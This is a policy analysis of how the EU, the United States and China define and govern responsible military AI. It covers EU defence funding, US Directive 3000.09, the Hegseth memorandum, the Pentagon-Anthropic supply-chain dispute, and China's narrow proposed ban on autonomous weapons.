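Since 2025 the EU has put far more effort into building weapons than into regulating them. The European Commission's *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030* (2025) argued for rearmament, attributing Europe's weakness in the face of a growing threat to decades of under-investment. Two months later the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025) created SAFE, a scheme of cheap long-term loans for governments that buy weapons together. Its priorities include AI, electronic warfare and drones. SAFE can lend up to €150 billion, as Defence Industry Europe's *European Union adopts €150 billion SAFE instrument for joint defence procurement*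 reported, about 16 times the Defence Fund's seven-year budget.

The member states' governments adopted SAFE under a treaty article for emergencies. The Parliament, which had written the human-control condition into the Defence Fund, had no vote. Generally, no more than 35 per cent of the cost of components may originate outside the EU, its close economic partners and Ukraine. Canada became the first non-European country to join SAFE, under a February 2026 agreement described in The Brussels Times' *EU's SAFE defence funding expands beyond Europe in landmark deal with Canada*.

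A smaller scheme, the European Defence Industry Programme, offers €1.5 billion in grants up to 2027. A recital in the text from the Council of the European Union rules out funding for products that international law prohibits, as the Defence Fund's rules also do. This rule does little about autonomous weapons because no treaty bans them, so the Parliament wanted a separate rule for the Fund.

The European Defence Agency also promotes the kind of weapons that its white paper says buyers should test carefully. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a completed business case for loitering munitions, a type of weapon that includes the Harpy and the Lancet, and says this opens the way to joint purchases. The European Commission wants new defence companies to bring their products to market faster and win contracts more easily, according to its plan for changing the defence industry.

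EU rules largely do not cover national military programmes. In 2024 France set up AMIAD, a defence ministry agency for AI with a budget of about €300 million a year. In 2023 Germany chose the Munich start-up Helsing to supply AI for electronic warfare on some of its Eurofighter jets. Both countries have worked with Spain on the Future Combat Air System, a project for a new generation of combat aircraft. A paper on responsible AI from that project, summarised by the European Defence Agency, deals with human oversight and accountability. France also has its own policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 its defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under a commander's control.

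The EU has been loosening its rules while spending has grown. Defence, long a sensitive matter for national governments, became an EU priority with its own regulatory framework in 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *2025 in review EU defense regulatory milestones*. One Council of the European Union text from that time is meant to remove "regulatory burdens for defence readiness", including by encouraging governments to use exemptions already available under EU chemicals law.

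The Commission then proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025. The package, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the high-risk duties, which make up a large part of the Act. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and that several countries had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and certify AI systems (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The EU also added prohibitions on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

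Csernatoni warned in May 2025, before the Omnibus, that the EU could lose its credibility as a setter of norms if it retreated from regulation. By then the Commission had already shelved a proposal to make companies liable for harm caused by their AI. The damage is hard to measure. The Omnibus changed very little for purely military AI, because the high-risk duties had never applied to it. It matters more as a signal. When Europeans urge a government to accept burdensome limits on its weapons, that government can reply that the EU postponed its own rules for civilian software when they became inconvenient.

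### Whether the Brussels effect extends to armies

The AI Act exempts armies but might still influence them through their suppliers. Many companies sell AI to both civilian and military customers, and security agencies often lack the money and skills to build their own. Vogiatzoglou doubts that systems built only for the exempt market would be profitable, so a defence ministry might buy the version that complies with the Act.

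However, she expects companies that serve both markets to make at least two versions, one compliant and one not, which would block the Brussels effect. Rising defence budgets make this more likely, because a large military order can pay for a separate version. It is hard to name an armed force outside Europe that has changed how it chooses targets because of the AI Act.

The evidence that the EU shapes civilian AI abroad is mixed. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, with special duties for "high-impact" systems that resemble the EU's high-risk category. But a company that can leave the European market does not have to follow EU rules elsewhere, and Meta said the same year that it would withhold a new AI model from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation.

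The AI Act's most influential provision on military AI may be its exemption for it. South Korea's AI law also excludes AI used solely for defence or national security, though the country may have had its own reasons, given the threat from North Korea. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows an exemption for national security too, which Vogiatzoglou attributes to the same political will among European governments that lay behind the AI Act's exemption.

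### The case for and against European influence

The EU's supporters can point out that the Defence Fund's condition on human control is unusually hard to undo. Changing the Fund's regulation requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, whereas a minister can rewrite a national policy. Lawmakers amended the regulation in December 2025, when rearmament was a priority, and opened the Fund to Ukraine but left the human-control condition unchanged.

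The condition also affects engineers early, because a company that wants the money has to explain, while the design can still change, who controls the weapon. Most projects bring together at least three organisations from three countries. Finnemore and Sikkink expected norms to become established through professional routines of this kind. Some members want to go further than the EU has agreed. The law firm CMS names Austria and the European Parliament among those calling for strict limits, and Austria is one of the leading advocates of a treaty.

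Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, argues that the Defence Fund shows member states can act together on defence, which weakens the claim that only national governments can regulate military AI. She wants the EU to lead a coalition for global rules and to adapt the AI Act's levels of risk for defence. Creutz, Javadi and colleagues (2024), in *The EU and Military AI Governance*, reach a similar view, but on the grounds that the EU trails the United States and China in developing AI and has few formal powers over defence, so rules and ideas are the main influence it can hope for.

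The Defence Fund's small budget weakens this argument. The Fund spends an average of €1.35 billion a year, about 0.3 per cent of what member states spent on defence in 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Fund pays for research and development and most defence spending goes on other things, but it does show how much spending the condition doesn't cover. A government can pay from its national budget for a weapon that the Fund would have to refuse, without breaking EU law.

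EU member states also still speak for themselves in UN talks on autonomous weapons, and sometimes disagree, although the European Parliament asked for a common position in 2018. Austria's campaign is therefore evidence of Austrian influence. Crediting it to the EU would require some evidence that membership made the campaign more effective, and a fair assessment would then also have to count the reluctant members.

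For now, the argument that the EU does not shape military AI is stronger. The EU has shown that a human-control rule can become binding law, and a future treaty could borrow the wording. But the EU is still some way from shaping what other countries regard as normal in war.

### How the EU does on the four tests

The EU's aims are partly normative. The Fund's condition would protect people in any country where a European weapon might be used, and it was not aimed at a rival's technology. But the Fund's general objective is to make the European arms industry more competitive and independent. The EU also does not lead in military AI, so we don't know whether it would support the same limits if it did.

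Persuasion worked better inside the EU than outside it. The Parliament got governments to accept a phrase that some of them resisted elsewhere, though it did so while negotiating a large budget. Ukrainian companies can now apply to the Fund but must accept the condition. This is a fairly benign exchange, and it does not show whether Ukraine's army has come to share the norm.

The EU does worst on adoption, the test of whether other countries take up its rule. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can take part in the Fund on the same terms as Ukraine, but the rule applies only to work funded by its grants. To clearly pass this test, the EU would need a country outside the Fund to change its law or its weapons purchases because of the European example.

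The EU has accepted a limit on military AI, but one that demands little sacrifice. The condition on what the Fund may develop is legally binding and has outlasted the first rush to rearm. It will continue after 2027 only if the rules for the next fund repeat it. In the AI Act, the member states exempted their armed forces entirely. Governments would give up more if they also refused to buy with their own money what the Fund may not develop. France comes close by rejecting fully autonomous weapons, but a later French government could drop this national policy.

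## What does the United States mean by responsible military AI?

The United States, like France, limits autonomous weapons mainly through national policy, which its government can rewrite. Since 2012 the main document has been Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense rule. Under it, a weapon counted as responsible if senior officials had approved it after tests and a legal review. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, redefined "responsible AI" as models that answer truthfully, without ideological bias, and that the armed forces may use for any lawful purpose.

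### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon replaced the 2012 directive in January 2023. The new version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The US requirement for human judgment does not mean that a person has to approve each attack, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, though many readers take it that way. A commander can exercise judgment by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the department's policy.

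The directive classifies weapons by who picks the target. Suppose a small munition can circle over a battlefield and recognise tanks. If an operator picks out one column of enemy tanks and the munition homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group that somebody has selected. If the munition can do both, the directive's stricter rules apply.

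Under those rules, three senior officials have to approve the weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, give the first approval before formal development. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that lawyers have done a preliminary review and that the developers have planned realistic tests. The weapon must also break off an attack, or ask an operator for instructions, if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended.

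The second approval comes before the weapon enters operational use, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief as one of the approving officials. By then the officials want results: tests that include an enemy's countermeasures, trained operators, a clear way to switch functions off, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways. If the algorithms, targets or expected surroundings change substantially, the weapon must go through approval again. An army with approval to use a weapon in forests might need a new one before sending it to a desert.

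The directive does not ban any weapon, and several kinds can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised defences that shoot at objects such as incoming missiles, to protect bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones;
- non-lethal systems that use no physical force, such as jammers, against equipment.

Cyber weapons and mines fall outside the directive altogether. In cases of "urgent military need" the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review.

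The directive also does not cover software that is not part of a weapon. A program like Israel's Lavender, which ranks people for possible attack, would probably not need senior review under it, even if officers relied heavily on its ranking. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the kill chain itself, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

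Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty, complained that the new directive repeated the old phrase about human judgment without clearing up its ambiguities. The glossary does not define the phrase. Defenders of the phrase think a fixed definition would suit some weapons and not others, and point to the review as the real safeguard. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 update, called the directive "a very responsible approach", and CSIS described the review as "incredibly rigorous". The review may well be rigorous, but the directive does not require the department to publish the results, so outsiders have little evidence for judging that.

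### From Pentagon principles to an international pledge

The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for all its AI in February 2020. Staff must use judgment and remain responsible for what the AI does. They must try to reduce unintended bias, and they must understand the systems well enough to audit them. Each system needs "explicit, well-defined uses" and must be tested for those uses, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly.

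The State Department promoted much the same ideas abroad in 2023 through the Political Declaration. The declaration, published with commentary in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, calls for AI to operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Its ten measures include legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence systems, and training that helps operators resist automation bias. It also calls on states to consider how they could use AI to better protect civilians.

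The Pentagon presented the declaration as American leadership. When 47 states had endorsed it, Vergun (2023) wrote in an official news article, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, that the United States was "leading global efforts to build strong norms". By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At a meeting that month, the endorsing states planned three working groups. Austria, one of the five countries that would lead them, also campaigns for a treaty and evidently saw no conflict between the two. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration.

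The declaration does not prohibit any weapon, require a person to approve an attack, or set up inspections. The first version, from February 2023, included a provision that states should keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the final version did not.

### The case for rules without a treaty

Americans who prefer this approach argue that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, so a separate AI treaty would add little. They also think legal rules should depend on how a weapon performs rather than how it works. If an autonomous weapon identified military targets more reliably than a tired soldier under fire, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths.

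They also argue that the declaration works faster than treaty talks. It gained 54 endorsements in little more than a year, whereas UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2014 without producing a treaty. They add that an army with little experience of AI can start copying American tests and training at once. But the comparison makes the declaration look better than it is, because endorsing a list of good practices is much easier than changing how an army buys weapons. The landmine treaty also shows that governments can agree on a ban quickly when enough of them want one.

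The last argument against a ban is that it would restrain only the countries that obey it. Autonomy depends largely on software, so an inspector examining a drone might not be able to tell whether it could attack without its pilot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that autonomous weapons could keep operating where communications fail. A country that gave them up might lose its drones to jamming while its enemy's kept flying. This is a serious objection to a total ban, but it also applies to a voluntary pledge. The declaration doesn't restrain China or Russia, the two rivals that worry Washington most.

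### "Any lawful use"

The change in American policy became visible abroad in November 2025, when the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American delegation said it feared "a global governance regime" for AI.

Hegseth's memorandum followed on 9 January 2026, under the letterhead of the Department of War, a second name the Pentagon had adopted in September 2025. Hegseth called for the department to become an "AI-first" force and for suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

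A section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" redefined responsible AI. It rejected models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. Officials had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Defense One (2026) described responsible AI as one of the "blockers" that the new strategy set out to remove. The memorandum itself, however, lists data sharing, hiring, contracting, and testing and certification among its blockers, and covers responsible AI in a separate section. The mention of testing seems more important than the rhetoric about idealism, since the 2023 directive relies on tests to show that a weapon is safe to use. Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The senior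 review of autonomous weapons is a department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive it, although the memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09.

The new contract language is also in some tension with the 2020 principles, which call for tests within well-defined uses. Nobody can test a general-purpose model for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon could answer that the contract only permits these uses, and that its staff still decide what each system is for and test it accordingly. Such testing would satisfy the principles, but a 30-day target makes it harder for staff to find the time.

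President Donald Trump then ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive itself. His memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, set a 90-day deadline and required a review every year afterwards. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), commanders remain personally accountable for meeting their obligations. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy.

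Annual review has some merit, because the 2012 text was not replaced for more than a decade. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked in a letter how the Pentagon would prevent a hurried revision from harming American and allied troops (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Tan thought the definitions only needed updating (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

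It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. The law requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The committees must also receive a report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed.

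The Pentagon has meanwhile begun to build a headquarters for such weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. According to an internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command should begin operating by October 2027, and its mission is to build affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind.

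Trump's statements about AI in general were mixed that autumn. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These statements fit his military policy fairly well, since NSPM-11 allows rules that his own administration writes and can revise every year.

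### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Biddle (2026) obtained the military contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI by suing for the records, and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* put Anthropic's contract at $200 million.

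Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers. It still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

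The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered officials to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from working with it, the Congressional Research Service reported. The Pentagon formalized the designation on 3 March and three days later told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label is more typical for companies suspected of links to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

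Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. The Pentagon mainly worried that a supplier might interfere with an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights, the numerical settings that determine a model's behaviour. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "kill switch".

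Hegseth had used two different laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

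On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that someone could "manipulate" a product so that it stops working properly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions did not matter. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

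Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and deception because the same law also refers to sabotage and to "maliciously" introducing unwanted functions. Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions and enforced them. Henderson warned that the company's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a threat.

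On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

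### A government's limits or a supplier's

The two courts decided what a government may do to a supplier that refuses to allow a particular use of its product. Neither had to decide whether an AI system should be allowed to choose whom to kill, and the wider question of who should set the limits is still unresolved.

The government has a good case that the choice belongs to elected officials, because they answer to voters and courts for how the country fights, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander might be allowed to carry out a lawful operation with one model but not with another. The limits could also change with the next version. Katsas noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever.

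The contract term "any lawful use" gives the Pentagon more freedom than it may seem to. US policy allows autonomous weapons, and the main restraint on them is a directive that the department itself writes, so the term leaves the department free to decide how much restraint there will be. The company that builds a model may also know more about its failures than the officers who use it. If a buyer overrules the company's warning about those failures, it takes a risk that legal review will not remove.

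The Pentagon could also have bought another model without calling Anthropic a security risk. The majority answered that contractors also used Claude, and that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over checking every use by every prime contractor. That is a reasonable explanation for removing Claude from military systems, but a weaker defence of the order that Lin blocked, which barred contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

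In practice, the government has prevailed inside the Pentagon, though not immediately. Six months after the removal order, officials were still preparing to move their classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A supplier's refusal can delay a military use while the customer looks for a replacement. It can stop the use only if other suppliers also refuse, which the contract rules in NSPM-11 make less likely.

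Congress could settle the matter by writing into law limits that neither a company nor a defence secretary could change alone. A Senate committee has approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but its vote does not make them law.

### The four tests before and after 2025

| Test | 2012 to 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
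|---|---|---|
| **Are its aims more than self-interested?** | Partly: testing and review would protect foreign civilians too, but the United States kept every weapon open to itself | Weakly: the stated goal is "Military AI Dominance" |
| **Does it work by persuasion?** | Largely: states could decline the declaration, and many did | Little sign of it abroad; heavy pressure on a supplier at home |
| **Do others adopt the norm?** | Partly: at least 54 endorsements, but few known changes in practice | No clear new adoption |
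| **Does it bind itself when that is costly?** | Partly: two senior reviews, with exemptions and a waiver | Less: testing is on a list of blockers and the directive is under revision |

The earlier policy did best on persuasion. Some endorsing states depend on American protection, and a few may have signed mainly to please Washington, but the declaration required so little that few would have needed pressure. For the same reason, the endorsements are limited evidence of adoption. Better evidence would be a country that changed its weapons reviews because of the American example. In March 2024 the declaration was also about ten states short of Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, which is roughly a third of all countries.

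It is harder to judge how much the directive restrained the United States itself. The two reviews took time and could have stopped a weapon, so the directive was more than publicity. But there is no public example of the United States giving up a useful weapon because of it, and any such decision would have been kept secret.

Supporters of the current administration can make a fair case that the change is smaller than it looks. The law of war still applies to American forces, and NSPM-11 holds commanders personally accountable. A federal judge has ruled against the president on military AI, which is hard to imagine in China or Russia. Supporters could also argue that a faster American military might deter a war in which many more civilians would die.

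Those points are mostly about obeying existing law. Under the earlier policy, the United States also asked its forces to follow steps that no treaty required, and invited other countries to do the same. Since 2025 the Pentagon has treated some of those steps as obstacles, which gives other governments less reason to accept them.

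## What does China mean by responsible military AI?

Chinese diplomats still describe responsible military AI in terms that the Pentagon dropped in 2026. They call for human control of weapons, warn against an AI arms race and, unlike the United States, say they would accept a treaty banning some autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is preparing for wars in which AI is involved in almost every decision. The diplomacy and the preparations conflict less than they seem to, because the ban China proposes is very narrow.

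### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese strategists describe military modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave armies engines and armour. "Informatization", which shaped PLA thinking from the 1990s, connected forces through digital networks. In the third stage, "intelligentized warfare", AI helps to run the fighting. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) shows how the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, made this the main model of future war.

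On an informatized battlefield, the network shows commanders what is happening, while on an intelligentized one, software also interprets that picture and proposes what to do. In a war over Taiwan, for example, a satellite might find a ship, a program might match the image with a drone's video, and another might recommend which missile unit should fire. Defense One reported in March 2025 that the PLA wants to combine such "dynamic kill networks" with psychological operations. Researchers at the National Defense University also want large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to speed up intelligence analysis and write code.

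According to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), military AI is a top priority for Xi Jinping, China's leader, and the PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the US military by the middle of the century. In September 2025 the military author Chai Shan wrote in the PLA's newspaper that air warfare would be "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

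Some outside specialists think the PLA expects too much of AI. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut to make up for a lack of combat experience. That could hide weaknesses in training and in how the services work together, which software will not fix.

### Military-civil fusion

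Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies, universities and laboratories into defence work. Much of it happens through ordinary contracts. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the PLA for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Traditional suppliers still lead, and 11 of the 15 organisations with the most awards were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 contract winners they classified reported no state ownership.

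Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to a news investigation excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", which links many sensors and weapons so that any of them can help complete an attack. Others covered the design of underwater drones and ways to make drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies.

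Commercial products can also be useful to the military with little change. The company JOUAV sells vertical-takeoff drones with software that combines data from thermal sensors. Defense One (2025) noted in September that an untrained crew on a fishing boat could use them to find ships at night, far beyond the horizon. If fishing boats did this in a war, the other side would find it harder to tell civilian vessels from military ones, and real fishermen would be in more danger.

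Many Chinese AI companies bid for military work, as American firms do, rather than being part of the army. But they have less freedom to refuse than American firms, because a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work when asked.

### What is in service and what is not

The PLA's best-known drones in service are large and expensive. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the US-based Institute for the Study of War, lists the Wing Loong-2, the CH-4 and the GJ-11, which are built mainly for long reconnaissance and strike missions. The PLA's fixed-wing drones resemble the American Reaper more than the cheap drones used in large numbers in Ukraine. An uncrewed aircraft is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because a pilot on the ground may make every decision to fire.

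ISW describes swarms as technology the PLA is still developing. The contracts with Shanghai Jiao Tong also suggest this, but an award shows only that the army has ordered something. Requests to suppliers are even weaker evidence of capability. Those in CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* include systems that recognise people by their faces or their walk, and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. The requests are a good guide to what the PLA wants, but some of the technology may never work.

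Parades are the least reliable source on what the PLA's autonomous systems can do. In Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. The audience could not tell how much any of them could do without an operator, or whether they would keep working under jamming. There is also little combat evidence to check the display against.

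### China's argument in its own terms

China set out its main principles in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (December 2021) and has repeated most of them since. The central principle is that countries should "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. China's reasoning is that a state with overwhelming superiority would make everyone else feel unsafe. Its rivals would then arm faster, and a miscalculation would become more likely.

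The paper also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. Many governments would welcome that principle, but Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it would not accept that an attack on the island violated another country's sovereignty.

China's position also includes equal rights to technology. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission, states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. The 2021 paper calls for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology. This is clearly aimed at American export controls, which China has a direct interest in ending. But countries without their own chip industry may also dislike the United States deciding who can buy the best processors.

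China wants the United Nations at the centre of rule-making. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control, published in English by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules made by blocs of countries. This objection fits the US-led Political Declaration, which began as an American draft. *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI* (Araya and He, 2024) points out that China stayed out of the declaration but endorsed the call to action from the 2023 REAIM summit on military AI. For autonomous weapons, China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum". The CCW treats large and small states alike, but its consensus rule also lets China block any decision it opposes.

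The white paper states clearly but briefly that people must bear ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons must be under human control. It also says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", which is hard to reconcile with the PLA's hope of matching or exceeding the United States. Beijing could reply that catching up with the strongest power is different from seeking absolute advantage. That would account for the hope of matching the United States, but it is less convincing as a defence of the hope of exceeding it.

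### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia were among them. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, as Fudan University reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

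Xi called the World AI Cooperation Organization an answer to "the call of the Global South", meaning developing countries, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. Its first priority is to help members build their own AI skills and services through training, joint research and technical cooperation, followed by practical cooperation between industries and support for the UN's role in governing AI. Military AI is not among its priorities. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), also a Xinhua report, says that joining will not place "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development.

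WAICO is independent of the UN, which is somewhat at odds with China's insistence that the UN should lead. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. China says the organisation follows the UN Charter and will support the UN's work. UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the signing and said that AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies.

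### A ban with five conditions

China's position on autonomous weapons depends on a definition. It listed five features in 2018, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls "somewhat narrow", and explained them more fully in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

- It carries enough payload to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
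- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposes a treaty to prohibit weapons that have all five of the characteristics it uses to define unacceptable autonomous weapons. The treaty would be modelled on the blinding lasers protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control and comply with international humanitarian law, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate acceptable weapons.

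Suppose an army releases 50 small armed drones over a beach where it expects a landing. The drones search for landing craft and soldiers in enemy uniform, and attack without human approval. Their software does not change in flight, and a commander can recall them by radio. Now suppose another army sends an armed robot into a city to shoot at anything warm that moves. The robot has no off switch, and it changes its tactics after every fight in ways its designers cannot predict.

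| Condition | Drones over the beach | Robot in the city |
|---|---|---|
| **Lethal** | Yes | Yes |
| **No human control during the task** | Arguable, since a commander can recall them | Yes |
| **Impossible to stop** | No | Yes |
| **Indiscriminate** | No, if they recognise targets as intended | Yes |
| **Learns beyond expectations** | No | Yes |
| **Covered by the ban?** | No | Yes |

China's proposed ban would not cover the drones, even though they choose whom to kill. It would cover the robot, but international humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. If the robot's makers added a working off switch, the robot would have only four of the five characteristics and would no longer clearly fall under the ban, even if nobody ever used the switch.

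If the enemy jams the drones' radio link, the commander can no longer suspend them. Under the definitions in China's paper, they are then neither acceptable nor unacceptable weapons. Taken literally, the requirement that people can suspend a weapon "at any time" would rule out many drones that armies want because they keep attacking under jamming. China would leave this requirement, the most demanding part of its position, to each government.

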